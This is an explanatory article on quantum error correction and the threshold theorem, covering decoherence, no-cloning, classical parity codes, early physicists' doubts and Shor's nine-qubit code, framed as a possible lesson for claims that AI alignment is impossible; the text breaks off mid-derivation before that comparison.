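# Quantum error correction, the threshold theorem and claims that something is impossible in principle

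## Qubits, decoherence and classical error correction

Quantum error correction protects the information in a quantum computer from noise. According to the threshold theorem, it can make a computation as reliable as anyone wants, provided the hardware's error rate is below a fixed value. In the mid-1990s, some leading physicists thought that noise would defeat every large quantum computer, however good the engineering became. Within about three years, other researchers had shown, in theory, how to overcome the problem. Some people ask whether this teaches anything about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend, because some authors argue that alignment is also impossible in principle.

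### Qubits, phase and measurement

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits. A qubit is a physical system with two distinguishable states, such as two energy levels of an atom or of a small superconducting circuit, which can also be in a combination of the two. Physicists write its state as

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the two basic states. The numbers a and b, called amplitudes, are complex numbers with |a|² + |b|² = 1. When neither amplitude is zero, the qubit is in a superposition.

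Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². It also leaves the qubit in the basis state matching the result, so the original a and b are lost and a second measurement repeats the first result. A single measurement therefore cannot determine the amplitudes of an unknown qubit.

Amplitudes also have a phase, which doesn't show up in these probabilities. Multiplying both amplitudes by the same complex number of size one has no observable effect, but changing the phase of one relative to the other does. For example, the states (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 differ only in a sign, and measuring either one directly gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. They can be told apart by applying a Hadamard gate before the measurement. A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits, and the Hadamard gate sends |0⟩ to (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ to (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2.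 It turns the state with the plus sign into exactly |0⟩ and the state with the minus sign into exactly |1⟩, because in each case the two contributions to the other outcome have opposite signs and cancel. This is interference, and quantum algorithms depend on arranging such cancellations on a large scale.

Like a classical bit, a qubit can suffer a bit flip, which swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. It can also suffer a phase flip, which reverses the relative sign between them. Directly measuring 0 or 1 would not reveal a phase flip, but the error spoils any later interference.

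*Battling Decoherence* (Preskill 2025, first published in 1999) compares a qubit to a colored ball, red or green, in a box with two doors. Someone who puts the ball in through door 1 and opens door 1 gets the same color back. If they open door 2 instead, they get a random color and the original information is lost. The doors stand for two ways of measuring the qubit, directly or after a Hadamard gate. Reading a qubit safely requires knowing which door was used to store it.

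### Entanglement and decoherence

Describing the state of two qubits takes four amplitudes, one each for |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩, and describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ. *Quantum computing 40 years later* (Preskill, 2021) points out that 300 qubits would take about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than anyone could write down using every atom in the visible universe. So many are needed because most joint states cannot be described by giving each qubit its own state.

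The controlled-NOT gate produces the standard example. It flips a target qubit if a control qubit is |1⟩ and does nothing if the control is |0⟩. Starting with the control in (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the target in |0⟩, the gate gives

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

A two-qubit state in which only |00⟩ and |11⟩ have nonzero amplitudes cannot be written as a product of two single-qubit states. The product of a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and c|0⟩ + d|1⟩ has amplitudes ac, ad, bc and bd for |00⟩, |01⟩, |10⟩ and |11⟩. If ac and bd are both nonzero, ad and bc must be nonzero as well, but in this state they are zero. The qubits are therefore entangled, which means the pair has a definite state but neither qubit has one of its own.

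Entanglement between qubits is what a quantum computer runs on. Entanglement between a qubit and its surroundings is what ruins it. Suppose a qubit starts in a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ and the nearby environment (stray light, vibrating atoms, electrical noise) starts in some state |E⟩. If the environment responds differently to |0⟩ than to |1⟩, the joint state becomes

a|0⟩|E₀⟩ + b|1⟩|E₁⟩

Decoherence is the loss of a quantum state's superposition through unwanted interaction with its surroundings. *Quantifying Decoherence* (2025) identifies entanglement with the surroundings as essentially the cause. In *Decoherence and the Transition from Quantum to Classical*, Zurek says that coherence "leaks out" into the environment.

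The damage is easy to miss because measuring the qubit directly still gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². It shows up if a = b = 1/√2 and a Hadamard gate is applied before the measurement. An isolated qubit would then give 0 every time, but the decohered qubit gives 0 with probability (1 + r)/2, where r measures the overlap between |E₀⟩ and |E₁⟩ (taken here as a real number between 0 and 1). If the environment has not reacted at all, r = 1 and the interference is intact. If |E₀⟩ and |E₁⟩ are perfectly distinguishable, r = 0 and the two results are equally likely. Decoherence of this kind therefore has the same effect on the qubit as a random phase flip with probability (1 − r)/2. This happens whenever the environment reacts, even if nobody examines it.

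Decoherence happens faster in large environments. Each particle that interacts with the qubit multiplies r by its own overlap, so r falls exponentially with the number of particles involved. Zurek's longer review, *Decoherence, einselection, and the quantum origins of the classical*, develops this point for a single qubit. If the qubit affects a thousand particles only slightly, leaving each with an overlap of 0.99, r is about 0.00004. This is also why nobody sees everyday objects in superposition.

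### The no-cloning theorem

Under the no-cloning theorem, no device can make a perfect copy of an arbitrary unknown quantum state, so spare copies cannot be used to protect such states from loss. The proof requires only that quantum evolution is linear, meaning that a superposition of inputs produces the same superposition of their outputs.

Suppose a machine copies both basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Feed it a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. By linearity the output has to be

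a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

Two genuine copies would instead be (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩), which multiplies out to

a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two expressions agree only if ab = 0, meaning the input was not a superposition. Wootters and Zurek (2025) explain in *The no-cloning theorem* that copying requires the square of the input, which a linear process cannot produce.

Quantum evolution preserves the overlap between any two states, but copying both states would square that overlap. A machine can therefore copy two different states only if their overlap equals its own square, which for distinct states means an overlap of zero. For example, a controlled-NOT gate whose target starts in |0⟩ copies both |0⟩ and |1⟩. A different machine can copy the two equal superpositions of |0⟩ and |1⟩ with plus and minus signs, but no single machine can copy both pairs. Classical information can be copied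 freely because it is always stored in distinguishable states.

The failed copy a|00⟩ + b|11⟩ has the same form as the decohered state above. An environment that reacts to 0 and 1 is in effect a copier for those two states, and its partial copies destroy the superposition.

Wootters and Zurek published the no-cloning theorem in *A single quantum cannot be cloned* (1982), and Dieks published it independently the same year. James Park had proved it twelve years earlier. According to *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* (2017), Park's article had been cited 11 times, never for this proof, while Wootters and Zurek's paper had been cited more than 2,000 times.

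Few people worried about this while quantum computers had no important use. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed, in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, how a quantum computer could factor large integers in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of digits, which would break the widely used RSA encryption system. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation*, Shor (2022) estimates that factoring numbers of cryptographic size would take something like a billion steps, so the value of the discovery depended on whether a quantum computer could stay reliable for that long.

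### Repetition and parity checks

Engineers had met the same question with ordinary computers, and had answered it. The simplest answer is the repetition code: store 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, and when reading the data back take a majority vote. If each bit flips with probability p, independently of the others, the vote goes wrong only when two or three bits have flipped. Two flips have probability 3p²(1 − p) and three have probability p³, which gives a total of

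3p² − 2p³

If each bit flips with probability p = 0.01, a majority vote over three copies fails with probability about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for an unprotected bit. Five copies reduce this to about 0.00001. The code helps whenever p is below one half, but the bits need regular checking and repair, which in the three-copy code must happen before a second bit flips.

Redundancy removes fewer errors when they are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together rather than independently. If one time in a thousand a power surge flips every copy at once, the failure rate cannot fall below one in a thousand, however many copies there are.

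Repetition is also wasteful. Richard Hamming of Bell Laboratories published a better method in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950). The Laboratories had built two relay computers for the US Army's Aberdeen Proving Grounds. Together they had 8,900 relays, and early on they suffered two or three relay failures a day. The machines could detect a failure but not fix it, so calculations left to run overnight or over a weekend often stopped.

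Hamming's best-known code stores four bits of data in seven positions. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, set so that each of the following groups contains an even number of 1s:

- positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Hamming's example of a valid string is 0111100. Flipping its fifth bit gives 0111000. The group starting at position 1 now has an odd number of 1s, which gives a 1. The group starting at position 2 is still even, so a 0 goes to the left of that 1. The group starting at position 4 is odd, so another 1 goes on the left. The result is 101, which is 5 in binary, the position of the faulty bit. Without an error, the result would have been 000.

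Any single flip shows up in this way, and the code uses seven bits to encode four, where repetition needs twelve. It works because any two valid strings differ in at least three positions, so a string with one error is still closer to the correct original than to any other valid string. The three-digit result, which coding theorists now call the syndrome, depends only on where the error is and not on the data, a property that later mattered for qubits. For example, every valid string with its fifth bit flipped gives 101.

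### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Both codes assume that checking is error-free. In a real computer, the checking circuits are made of the same fallible parts as everything else. John von Neumann addressed this harder problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, based on lectures he gave at the California Institute of Technology in 1952 and published in 1956. He assumed that every component fails with some probability ε each time it operates, independently of all the others.

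Without countermeasures the outlook is poor. A simple memory loop that makes an error with probability ε on each cycle gradually forgets, and after enough cycles its content is equally likely to be right or wrong. Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and pass their outputs through a majority gate, itself faulty. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the gate's output is wrong with probability

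ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the repetition formula again, and the rest accounts for the gate's own faults. If a machine applies the step repeatedly with ε = 0.01 and a starting error of 0.2, successive rounds give errors of about 0.11, 0.044, 0.016 and 0.011, and the error then settles just above 0.01. With ε = 0.2 and a starting error of 0.01, the rounds give 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30, and the error rises towards one half, where the output carries no information. When ε is below 1/6, the voting removes errors faster than the faulty gates add them.

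That calculation was heuristic because it assumed that the inputs to each vote always ought to agree. Von Neumann needed ε below 0.0073 for a construction that works for any circuit. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) describes later work by other researchers, who found sharp thresholds for several kinds of gate. Reliable computation is possible below these thresholds and impossible at or above them.

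Triplication has two serious defects. The final answer can never be more reliable than the gate that produces it, and the number of components roughly triples with each additional step. Von Neumann estimated that a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many components.

He removed both with a scheme he called multiplexing. A bundle of N wires carries each bit, and the machine never reduces the bundle to a single wire. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes, and if at most 7% are on, it means no. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After every operation the bundle passes through a restoring stage, which splits the wires, shuffles them and feeds them in threes to majority gates. If the gates themselves are free of faults, a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong emerges with about 2.8% wrong. The shuffling is meant to keep the three inputs to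 each gate statistically independent, because otherwise the machine can perpetuate its own errors.

Von Neumann also worked out the numbers for a version built from another type of gate. In that version, larger bundles reduce the error without limit if ε is below about 0.0107, but no bundle size helps above that. At ε = 0.005, his table gives a malfunction probability of 2.7% for 1,000 wires, four in a million for 5,000 and less than two in ten billion for 10,000. Components of fixed, mediocre quality can therefore support a computation of any length, provided they are better than a threshold.

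With von Neumann's technique, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 wires in place of each one to run eight hours between errors. He called this impractical for the technology of the day, but not unreasonable for the tiny components of the human nervous system. He also admitted that constant and independent failure rates were unrealistic, and did not treat the more general case. Electronic components soon became so reliable that the question was no longer urgent, and threshold theorems for classical machines now get little discussion, as nLab's *error threshold theorem* (2025) notes.

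Computing reliably with unreliable parts is harder for quantum computers. Von Neumann's restoring stage copies bits by splitting wires, then reads the bits to compare them. An unknown qubit cannot be copied, and reading it generally disturbs its state. This was a large part of why so many physicists expected quantum computing to fail.

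## Why physicists thought quantum computers could not work

In May 1994, about a month after Shor found his factoring algorithm, the computer scientist Umesh Vazirani presented it at a conference at the Santa Fe Institute. Rolf Landauer, an IBM physicist who had studied the physical limits of computing for more than thirty years, objected that quantum computers did not seem to allow fault tolerance. Engineers can design an ordinary computer so that a few faulty parts do not ruin the result, but nobody yet knew how to do this for a quantum computer. Shor remembers Landauer's objection as the one big objection to the field.

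Preskill names Landauer, William Unruh and Serge Haroche among the very good physicists who doubted that quantum computers could ever work effectively, and notes that they knew decoherence well. The three published calculations about particular kinds of machine, along with their judgments about whether any other kind could do better, but no proof that quantum computing is impossible. Nearly all of the calculations are for a machine without error correction.

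### How accurate each step had to be

Without error correction, a computation of N steps needs each step to be accurate to about 1/N. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the result. The whole computation then succeeds with probability

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

which is close to one only if p is well below 1/N. For a billion steps, an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a 90% chance of success, 10⁻⁹ gives 37%, and 10⁻⁸ gives about 0.005%.

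Small inaccuracies lead to much the same requirement. Many quantum gates rotate a qubit's state by some angle, and no real device delivers exactly the intended angle. A gate that rotates |0⟩ by an unwanted angle δ, in radians, turns it into

cos(δ/2)|0⟩ + sin(δ/2)|1⟩

If N gates each rotate a qubit too far by an angle δ in the same direction, the probability of reading 1 instead of 0 is sin²(Nδ/2), so δ has to be smaller than about 1/N to keep this error small. An overshoot of a thousandth of a degree per gate would turn |0⟩ completely into |1⟩ after 180,000 gates, and factoring needs about a billion.

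Errors in random directions partly cancel. They add up like the steps of a random walk, to a total of about √N × δ, so δ only has to be below about 1/√N. Preskill (1998), in *Quantum computing*, makes the same comparison using probabilities. Random errors make the probability of failure grow in proportion to the number of gates, while systematic errors make it grow with the square of that number, because their amplitude grows in proportion to the number of gates.

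According to Shor's *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation*, the best earlier estimate was that a circuit of t gates could tolerate inaccuracy and decoherence of order 1/t per gate. A sufficiently accurate machine would therefore work. A less accurate one is bound to fail only if its errors remain until the end of the computation, but in 1994 nobody knew how to remove them. Shor recalls that experimental physicists considered an accuracy of one part in a billion absolutely impossible.

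### Unruh: heat limits the length of a calculation

The Santa Fe conference also drew in Unruh, a theorist from the University of British Columbia. By June 1994, he had worked out how long a memory of L qubits could hold a superposition, in *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers*. He coupled each qubit, with strength ε, to its own heat bath, a large environment at a fixed temperature. In his main model, the bath reacts to whether the qubit is 0 or 1 but never flips it. He left out the computation itself, which he expected only to make the loss of coherence worse.

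After a time t, the bath has reduced the qubit's coherence by a factor J. This is the overlap r from the earlier account of decoherence, so one qubit in an equal superposition survives unharmed with probability (1 + J)/2. Quantum algorithms typically use an equal superposition of all L-bit numbers, which survives with probability

((1 + J)/2)ᴸ ≈ e^(−L(1 − J)/2)

when J is close to one. With J = 0.99, a single qubit has a 99.5% chance of surviving, but a thousand qubits have a chance of only 0.7%.

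How fast J falls depends on the thermal time scale, ħ/k_BT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Before this time has passed, the logarithm of J falls only as ε² times the logarithm of t. Afterwards, it falls as ε² times t itself. Unruh then assumed that the calculation takes a time proportional to Lᵃ, for some power a greater than one. Leaving out constants, the logarithm of the probability of staying coherent is

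- −ε²L ln L, if the calculation finishes within the thermal time
- −ε²Lᵃ⁺¹, if it takes much longer

Better engineering therefore helps much less in long calculations than in short ones. In a short calculation, reducing ε² to a tenth of its value allows numbers almost ten times as long. In a long one with a = 2, the same improvement allows numbers only about 2.2 times as long, because the extra running time offsets most of the gain.

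Unruh considered factoring a 1,000-bit number, which he assumed would take at least a million steps. He estimated the thermal time at one kelvin as about a billionth of a second, so the computer would have to run at optical frequencies, around 10¹⁵ steps a second. His formula actually gives about 8 × 10⁻¹² seconds, which would require a speed more than a hundred times higher.

He called the result a "(weak) limit" on how long a quantum calculation can take. The limit depends on the type of bath. His main formulas apply to the most familiar type, but he noted that for some baths with weaker low-frequency disturbances, J stays essentially constant over time.

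The larger gap is that the calculation describes a memory without error correction. Unruh asked whether a computer could still be useful after its state had lost coherence, and wrote, "I cannot answer this in general." He ruled out one strategy, rerunning the program until one run happened to stay coherent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with L, which cancels the advantage of using a quantum computer. He did not consider correcting errors during the run.

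In *Quantum Computers and Dissipation*, Palma, Suominen and Ekert analyzed a more general environment, including the case where nearby qubits share the same noise. They concluded that better technology would help to factor bigger numbers but would not change the exponential growth of the error rate. This is correct for unprotected qubits, but it limits quantum computing in general only if qubits cannot be protected.

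### Haroche and Raimond: too many gates in a qubit's lifetime

Unruh had left out the gates. Two physicists in Paris, Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond, built their argument on them in an article for the magazine *Physics Today* in August 1996. Haroche and Raimond (1996), in *Quantum Computing*, judged a machine by the ratio

R = T/t

where T is now the relaxation time of a single qubit, roughly how long it lasts before the environment disturbs it, and t is the time one gate takes. If the computer performs G gates one after another, it runs for a time Gt. Each of its n qubits suffers about Gt/T disturbances in that time, so the whole machine suffers about nG/R. Since a single disturbance can ruin the computation, R has to be at least about nG, the number of qubits times the number of gates.

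Even factoring a four-bit number would take about 20 qubits and 20,000 gates, so R would have to be about 400,000. Haroche and Raimond called this a very optimistic figure for the best systems of the time. They then considered a 400-bit number. R grows at least as the cube of the number's length, so it would have to be a million times larger, or about 4 × 10¹¹. David Wineland's group had recently demonstrated a trapped-ion gate that took a tenth of a millisecond. With gates of that speed, each qubit would have to last for more than a year.

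The cube is a cautious assumption. Plenio and Knight (1995), in *Realistic lower bounds for the factorization time of large numbers*, counted about 5L qubits and 1,000 × L³ gates to factor an L-bit number. The product of these two counts grows as L⁴ and is about 10¹⁴ for 400 bits.

Haroche and Raimond argued that engineers could not count on making gates faster and qubits longer-lived at the same time. Nobody knew of a system in which gate time and qubit lifetime were independent, because the interaction that links qubits also brings in noise. In Wineland's gate, a laser moves the ion between two stable states by way of a short-lived excited state, which the ion should never occupy. A stronger laser makes the gate faster but also makes the ion more likely to enter the excited state and emit light, which destroys the superposition.

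They concluded from this that R cannot be much larger than the inverse cube of the fine-structure constant, which is about 1/137 and sets the strength of the interaction between light and matter. This limits R to roughly 3 × 10⁶ for any gate that uses ordinary optical transitions, which is enough for a four-bit number but about 100,000 times too small for a 400-bit number.

Plenio and Knight had shown how the same trade-off affects the running time. An atomic state that decays slowly also responds weakly to light, so storing qubits in long-lived states makes the gates slow. In a leading design for an ion-trap computer, by Ignacio Cirac and Peter Zoller, the minimum time for factoring therefore grows as L⁸ instead of L³. Plenio and Knight put the minimum for a four-bit number at 259 seconds. At that rate of growth, it would be about 800 years for 40 bits and about 80 billion years for 400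 bits. The one possible way out they saw was to store qubits in states separated by microwave rather than optical frequencies. These states decay far more slowly, but microwaves are hard to aim at a single ion because their wavelengths are so long.

These results about gates driven by light are solid, but Haroche and Raimond stated that the ceiling applies "if nothing is done to correct for decoherence". Plenio and Knight likewise required that practically no qubit decay during the entire computation. With error correction, the number of gates a machine can perform no longer has to be smaller than R.

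### Landauer: nothing restores a drifting qubit

Landauer based his view that such correction was impossible on a difference between digital and analog computers. Digital computers are reliable because they keep returning signals to standard values. If 5 volts stands for 1 and a signal has drifted to 4.8 volts, the next gate can push it back to 5, because 4.8 does not stand for anything else. Physicists in this debate called this process restandardization. In an analog computer, which represents numbers by continuous quantities, 4.8 volts could be the correct value, so there is no way to tell that the signal has drifted.

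A qubit looks like an analog device. If 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩ drifts to about 0.61|0⟩ + 0.79|1⟩, the result is also a valid state. DiVincenzo and Loss report in *Quantum Information is Physical* (1997) that Landauer therefore told the field's early researchers that they could not correct errors in a quantum computation, and that such a computation "lacked a crucial element that defines computation itself".

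A stronger version of this point starts from the fact that restandardizing a signal discards information, because it maps many drifted values onto one correct value. The evolution of an isolated quantum system preserves the overlap between any two states, so it cannot merge two different states into one. An isolated quantum computer therefore cannot restandardize its own state. This is proven, but Landauer's conclusion also requires the assumptions that the computer must stay isolated throughout and that every possible state of its qubits must count as valid data. DiVincenzo, who had helped to develop error correction, and Loss agreed with Landauer that a qubit is analog, but not that this rules out correction.

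He also argued that imperfections could make a computation turn around and run backwards. In *Information is Physical*, Landauer (1991) discussed a design by Richard Feynman in which no external clock drives the machine. The computation moves through its sequence of states as an electron wave moves along a row of identical atoms. If the atoms are not quite identical, each irregularity reflects part of the wave, and the part that gets through shrinks exponentially with the length of the row, an effect called localization. Landauer expected something similar if the energy of the computer's state depended slightly on its exact pattern of 0s and 1s. If, for example, the transmitted part shrank by a factor of e (about 2.7) every million steps, a computation of a billion steps would have a chance of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of reaching the end.

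Localization is a real effect, but the argument applies only to machines of this kind. Landauer himself noted that events that dissipate energy prevent localization by disrupting the reflections. He said that in designs that an outside influence drives from step to step, imperfections would send part of the state in the wrong direction, but that it was not yet clear whether the consequences would be as severe.

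Landauer complained that theorists described a Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system evolves, but not an apparatus. In his 1994 paper *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, he wrote that advocates of quantum computing had not yet asked what happens when the real Hamiltonian differs slightly from the intended one. This was a fair description of the early proposals.

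Most of that article is about mistaken claims of physical limits on computing, some of them his own. He wrote of the search for ultimate limits, "All of the first answers have been misleading." In the 1950s, many physicists assumed that every logical step has to dissipate a minimum amount of energy. Landauer argued in 1961 that only discarding information requires this, but he wrongly thought that computers had to discard it. His colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that they didn't, and Landauer took months to accept it.

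Rolf Landauer's published statements about quantum computing were mostly cautious. In 1991 he wrote that coherent quantum computation "may be unachievable in practice". *How Peter Shor Changed Physics*, a set of slides on the field's history, quotes his 1995 warning that small errors will "accumulate and cause the computation to go off track". He also suggested that every paper on quantum computing carry a footnote. *Head and heart of the physics of information*, the physicist Seth Lloyd's 1999 obituary of him in Nature, quotes the footnote, which ends by saying that the proposal "probably will not work". *Quantum information is exciting and important* (Physics Today, 2021) calls the footnote sardonic.

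### Four obstacles to correcting errors

Landauer's argument was one of several reasons to doubt that quantum error correction could exist. In *Reliable quantum computers*, Preskill writes that as late as mid-1995 researchers had no clear idea whether or how it would work, and he lists four apparent obstacles.

Phase errors have no classical counterpart. A classical code cannot detect them because it checks only for bits that have flipped between 0 and 1. This looked serious because, in Unruh's calculations, qubits generally lost their phase much faster than they flipped. Researchers had no method for correcting phase errors, but no one had proved that correcting them was impossible.

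Quantum errors are also continuous. A classical bit has either flipped or not, but a qubit can be off by any angle, and many tiny rotations can add up to a large one. It seemed that a method for repairing complete flips would miss a rotation of a thousandth of a degree. This objection assumed, without proof, that correcting a small error requires measuring its size.

Another objection was that correcting an error requires information about it, and the obvious way to get this, reading the qubits and comparing them, destroys the superposition. Quantum mechanics does rule out learning the amplitudes of an unknown qubit without disturbing it. But the objection also depended on an unproved assumption that finding an error always means learning something about the amplitudes. In Hamming's classical code, the syndrome already identified the faulty bit without revealing the data.

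Finally, the no-cloning theorem seemed to rule out redundancy. Shor lists three ways to protect a classical computer, all of which seemed to need copies. Engineers can save the state of the computation at intervals and return to the last saved state after a failure, but saving a quantum state while continuing to use it means copying it. They can run several copies of the computation and replace any that go wrong, but replacing a bad copy means copying a good one. Error-correcting codes also rely on redundancy, so they looked impossible too.

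The no-cloning theorem is correct, but physicists who thought it ruled out quantum error correction assumed that redundancy has to consist of copies. Hamming's code, unlike the repetition code, uses parity checks instead of copies.

### Would correction add more errors than it removed?

By August 1996, researchers had published codes that overcame these obstacles. Haroche and Raimond knew about them and remarked that people would have thought such schemes impossible until very recently, but they objected that the schemes would not work well enough. They compared error correction to a watchdog that has to notice and repair each accident. Error correction relies on entangled states of three or more qubits, which nobody had yet prepared. The computer loses coherence if an error is missed, and every imperfection in the additional operations causes new errors.

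They concluded that error correction would become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates, unless someone discovered new physics, and that large-scale quantum computing would remain "an impossible dream for the foreseeable future". Wineland and his colleague Christopher Monroe disputed this in a letter to the magazine.

*Decoherence limits to quantum computation using trapped ions* calculated limits on the size of the numbers that trapped-ion computers could factor, with and without error correction. Correction allowed larger numbers, but the study still found it highly unlikely that quantum computers would factor big numbers "within the present models of quantum computation".

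Haroche and Raimond were right that correction circuits introduce errors of their own, but they did not estimate in their article whether the circuits would add more errors than they removed. Von Neumann had made that comparison for classical gates forty years earlier and found that the answer depends on how often the gates fail.

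## How a code repairs a qubit without reading it

The codes that Haroche and Raimond doubted overcome all four apparent obstacles to quantum error correction. Each code spreads one qubit of data, the logical qubit, over several pieces of hardware, the physical qubits. The computer then measures how the physical qubits compare with one another, which locates an error without reading the data. The simplest example corrects only bit flips, but the full codes use the same method.

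### The three-qubit bit-flip code

To encode a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, the computer adds two qubits in the state |0⟩ and applies two controlled-NOT gates. The data qubit is the control for both gates, and each gate has one of the new qubits as its target. This gives

a|000⟩ + b|111⟩

The no-cloning theorem allows this encoding because the result, like the failed copy a|00⟩ + b|11⟩, does not contain copies of the original state. *Quantum Error Correction* (Roffe, 2019) describes the encoding as distributing the information across an entangled state. None of the three qubits has the original state by itself.

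Suppose noise now flips the second qubit, which gives

a|010⟩ + b|101⟩

Reading all three qubits would give 010 or 101. Either result would reveal the error, but a and b would be lost. The computer instead measures two parities: whether the first and second qubits agree, and whether the second and third agree. Both pairs disagree in 010 and in 101, so the measurement does not distinguish between the two halves of the superposition.

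To compare the first two qubits, the computer uses an ancilla, a helper qubit that starts in |0⟩. It applies a controlled-NOT gate from the first qubit to the ancilla and another from the second qubit to the same ancilla. The ancilla flips once for each 1, so it ends in |1⟩ if the two qubits differ and in |0⟩ if they agree. A second ancilla does the same for the second and third qubits. The standard circuit, which *Introduction to Quantum Error Correction with Stabilizer Codes* (2025) sets out, therefore needs two ancillas and four gates. After the flip of the second qubit, the five qubits are in the state

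(a|010⟩ + b|101⟩)|11⟩

The ancillas are not entangled with the data. Measuring them always gives 1 and 1, whatever a and b are, so the result carries no information about a and b and does not disturb them. If the ancillas had ended in different states for the two halves of the superposition, they would have become entangled with the data and caused decoherence.

The pair of results is the syndrome. There are four possible syndromes, one for each single flip and one for no flip, as in the table that *Holomorphic Quantum Error Correction Codes* (2026) gives:

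| Error | Qubits 1 and 2 | Qubits 2 and 3 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | agree | agree | none |
| Qubit 1 flips | differ | agree | flip qubit 1 |
| Qubit 2 flips | differ | differ | flip qubit 2 |
| Qubit 3 flips | agree | differ | flip qubit 3 |

In the example, both pairs differ. The computer flips the second qubit again and recovers a|000⟩ + b|111⟩ exactly.

The code fails if two qubits flip. *A Logarithmic Bayesian Approach to Quantum Error Detection* (2021) works through the case in which the second and third qubits flip. The state becomes a|011⟩ + b|100⟩, which has the same syndrome as if only the first qubit had flipped. The computer then flips the first qubit and gets a|111⟩ + b|000⟩, in which a and b are swapped. If each qubit flips independently with probability p, this kind of failure has probability 3p² − 2p³, as in the classical repetition code.

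### Phase flips and the nine-qubit code

The three-qubit code makes phase flips worse. A phase flip on any one of the three qubits turns the encoded state into

a|000⟩ − b|111⟩

A phase flip on any of the three physical qubits leaves both pairs in agreement, so the syndrome shows no error, but it also flips the phase of the logical qubit. As Shor points out, the code therefore makes phase errors about three times as likely. In most hardware, qubits lose phase faster than they flip, so this code would usually do more harm than good.

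Shor's solution uses the Hadamard gate, which turns phase flips into bit flips and bit flips into phase flips. Let |+⟩ stand for (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ for (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A phase flip swaps |+⟩ and |−⟩ in the same way as a bit flip swaps |0⟩ and |1⟩. The computer can therefore protect a qubit against phase flips by encoding it as

a|+++⟩ + b|−−−⟩

To find an error, the code applies a Hadamard gate to each qubit, which turns |+⟩ into |0⟩ and |−⟩ into |1⟩. It then runs the same two parity checks as before and applies the Hadamard gates again to undo the change. This code corrects one phase flip, but it makes the encoded qubit about three times as likely to be damaged by a bit flip, because a bit flip on any one qubit changes |−−−⟩ to −|−−−⟩.

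Unruh's main model of a quantum memory had only phase errors, so this code suits it. In *A Theory of Quantum Error-Correcting Codes* (1995), Knill and Laflamme calculated how well the code performs when each qubit loses coherence to its own environment. For weak decoherence, the probability of an error falls from p to about 3p². In Unruh's model, a thousand unprotected qubits with a coherence of 0.99 have a 0.7% chance of surviving. If the computer stores each one in three physical qubits and corrects them once, without mistakes, the chance of an error falls to 0.0075% per logical qubit, and the whole memory has about a 93% chance of surviving.

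To protect against both kinds of error, Shor combined the two codes by concatenation, which means encoding each qubit of one code again in another. He first encoded the data in three qubits with the phase-flip code and then encoded each of those in three more with the bit-flip code. The two logical basis states are

|0_L⟩ = (|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√8

|1_L⟩ = (|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√8

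In each block of three, the two parity checks from the bit-flip code find any single bit flip. A phase flip changes the sign inside one block, for example from |000⟩ + |111⟩ to |000⟩ − |111⟩, and the computer finds it by comparing the signs of neighboring blocks. To compare two blocks, it applies Hadamard gates to their six qubits, which turns a block with a plus sign into a combination of strings with an even number of 1s and a block with a minus sign into a combination of strings with an odd number. The six qubits together then contain an even number of 1s if the signs agree and an odd number if they differ.

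The code needs eight checks, six for bit flips and two for phase flips. The two phase checks show which block has the wrong sign but not which of its three qubits caused it. The correction doesn't depend on which qubit it was, because applying a phase flip to any qubit in the block restores the sign. If one qubit suffers both a bit flip and a phase flip, the two sets of checks find them separately. Nine physical qubits are therefore enough to protect one logical qubit against a bit flip, a phase flip or both on any one of the nine.

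### Why small errors become whole flips

Although quantum errors are continuous, every possible disturbance of a single qubit is a combination of just four cases. Laflamme, Miquel and colleagues, in *Perfect Quantum Error Correction Code*, start from the most general interaction between a qubit and its environment. In this interaction |0⟩ partly stays |0⟩ and partly becomes |1⟩, |1⟩ does likewise, and a different environment state can accompany each of the four outcomes. Collecting the terms gives

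(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)|E_none⟩ + (a|1⟩ + b|0⟩)|E_bit⟩ + (a|0⟩ − b|1⟩)|E_phase⟩ + (a|1⟩ − b|0⟩)|E_both⟩

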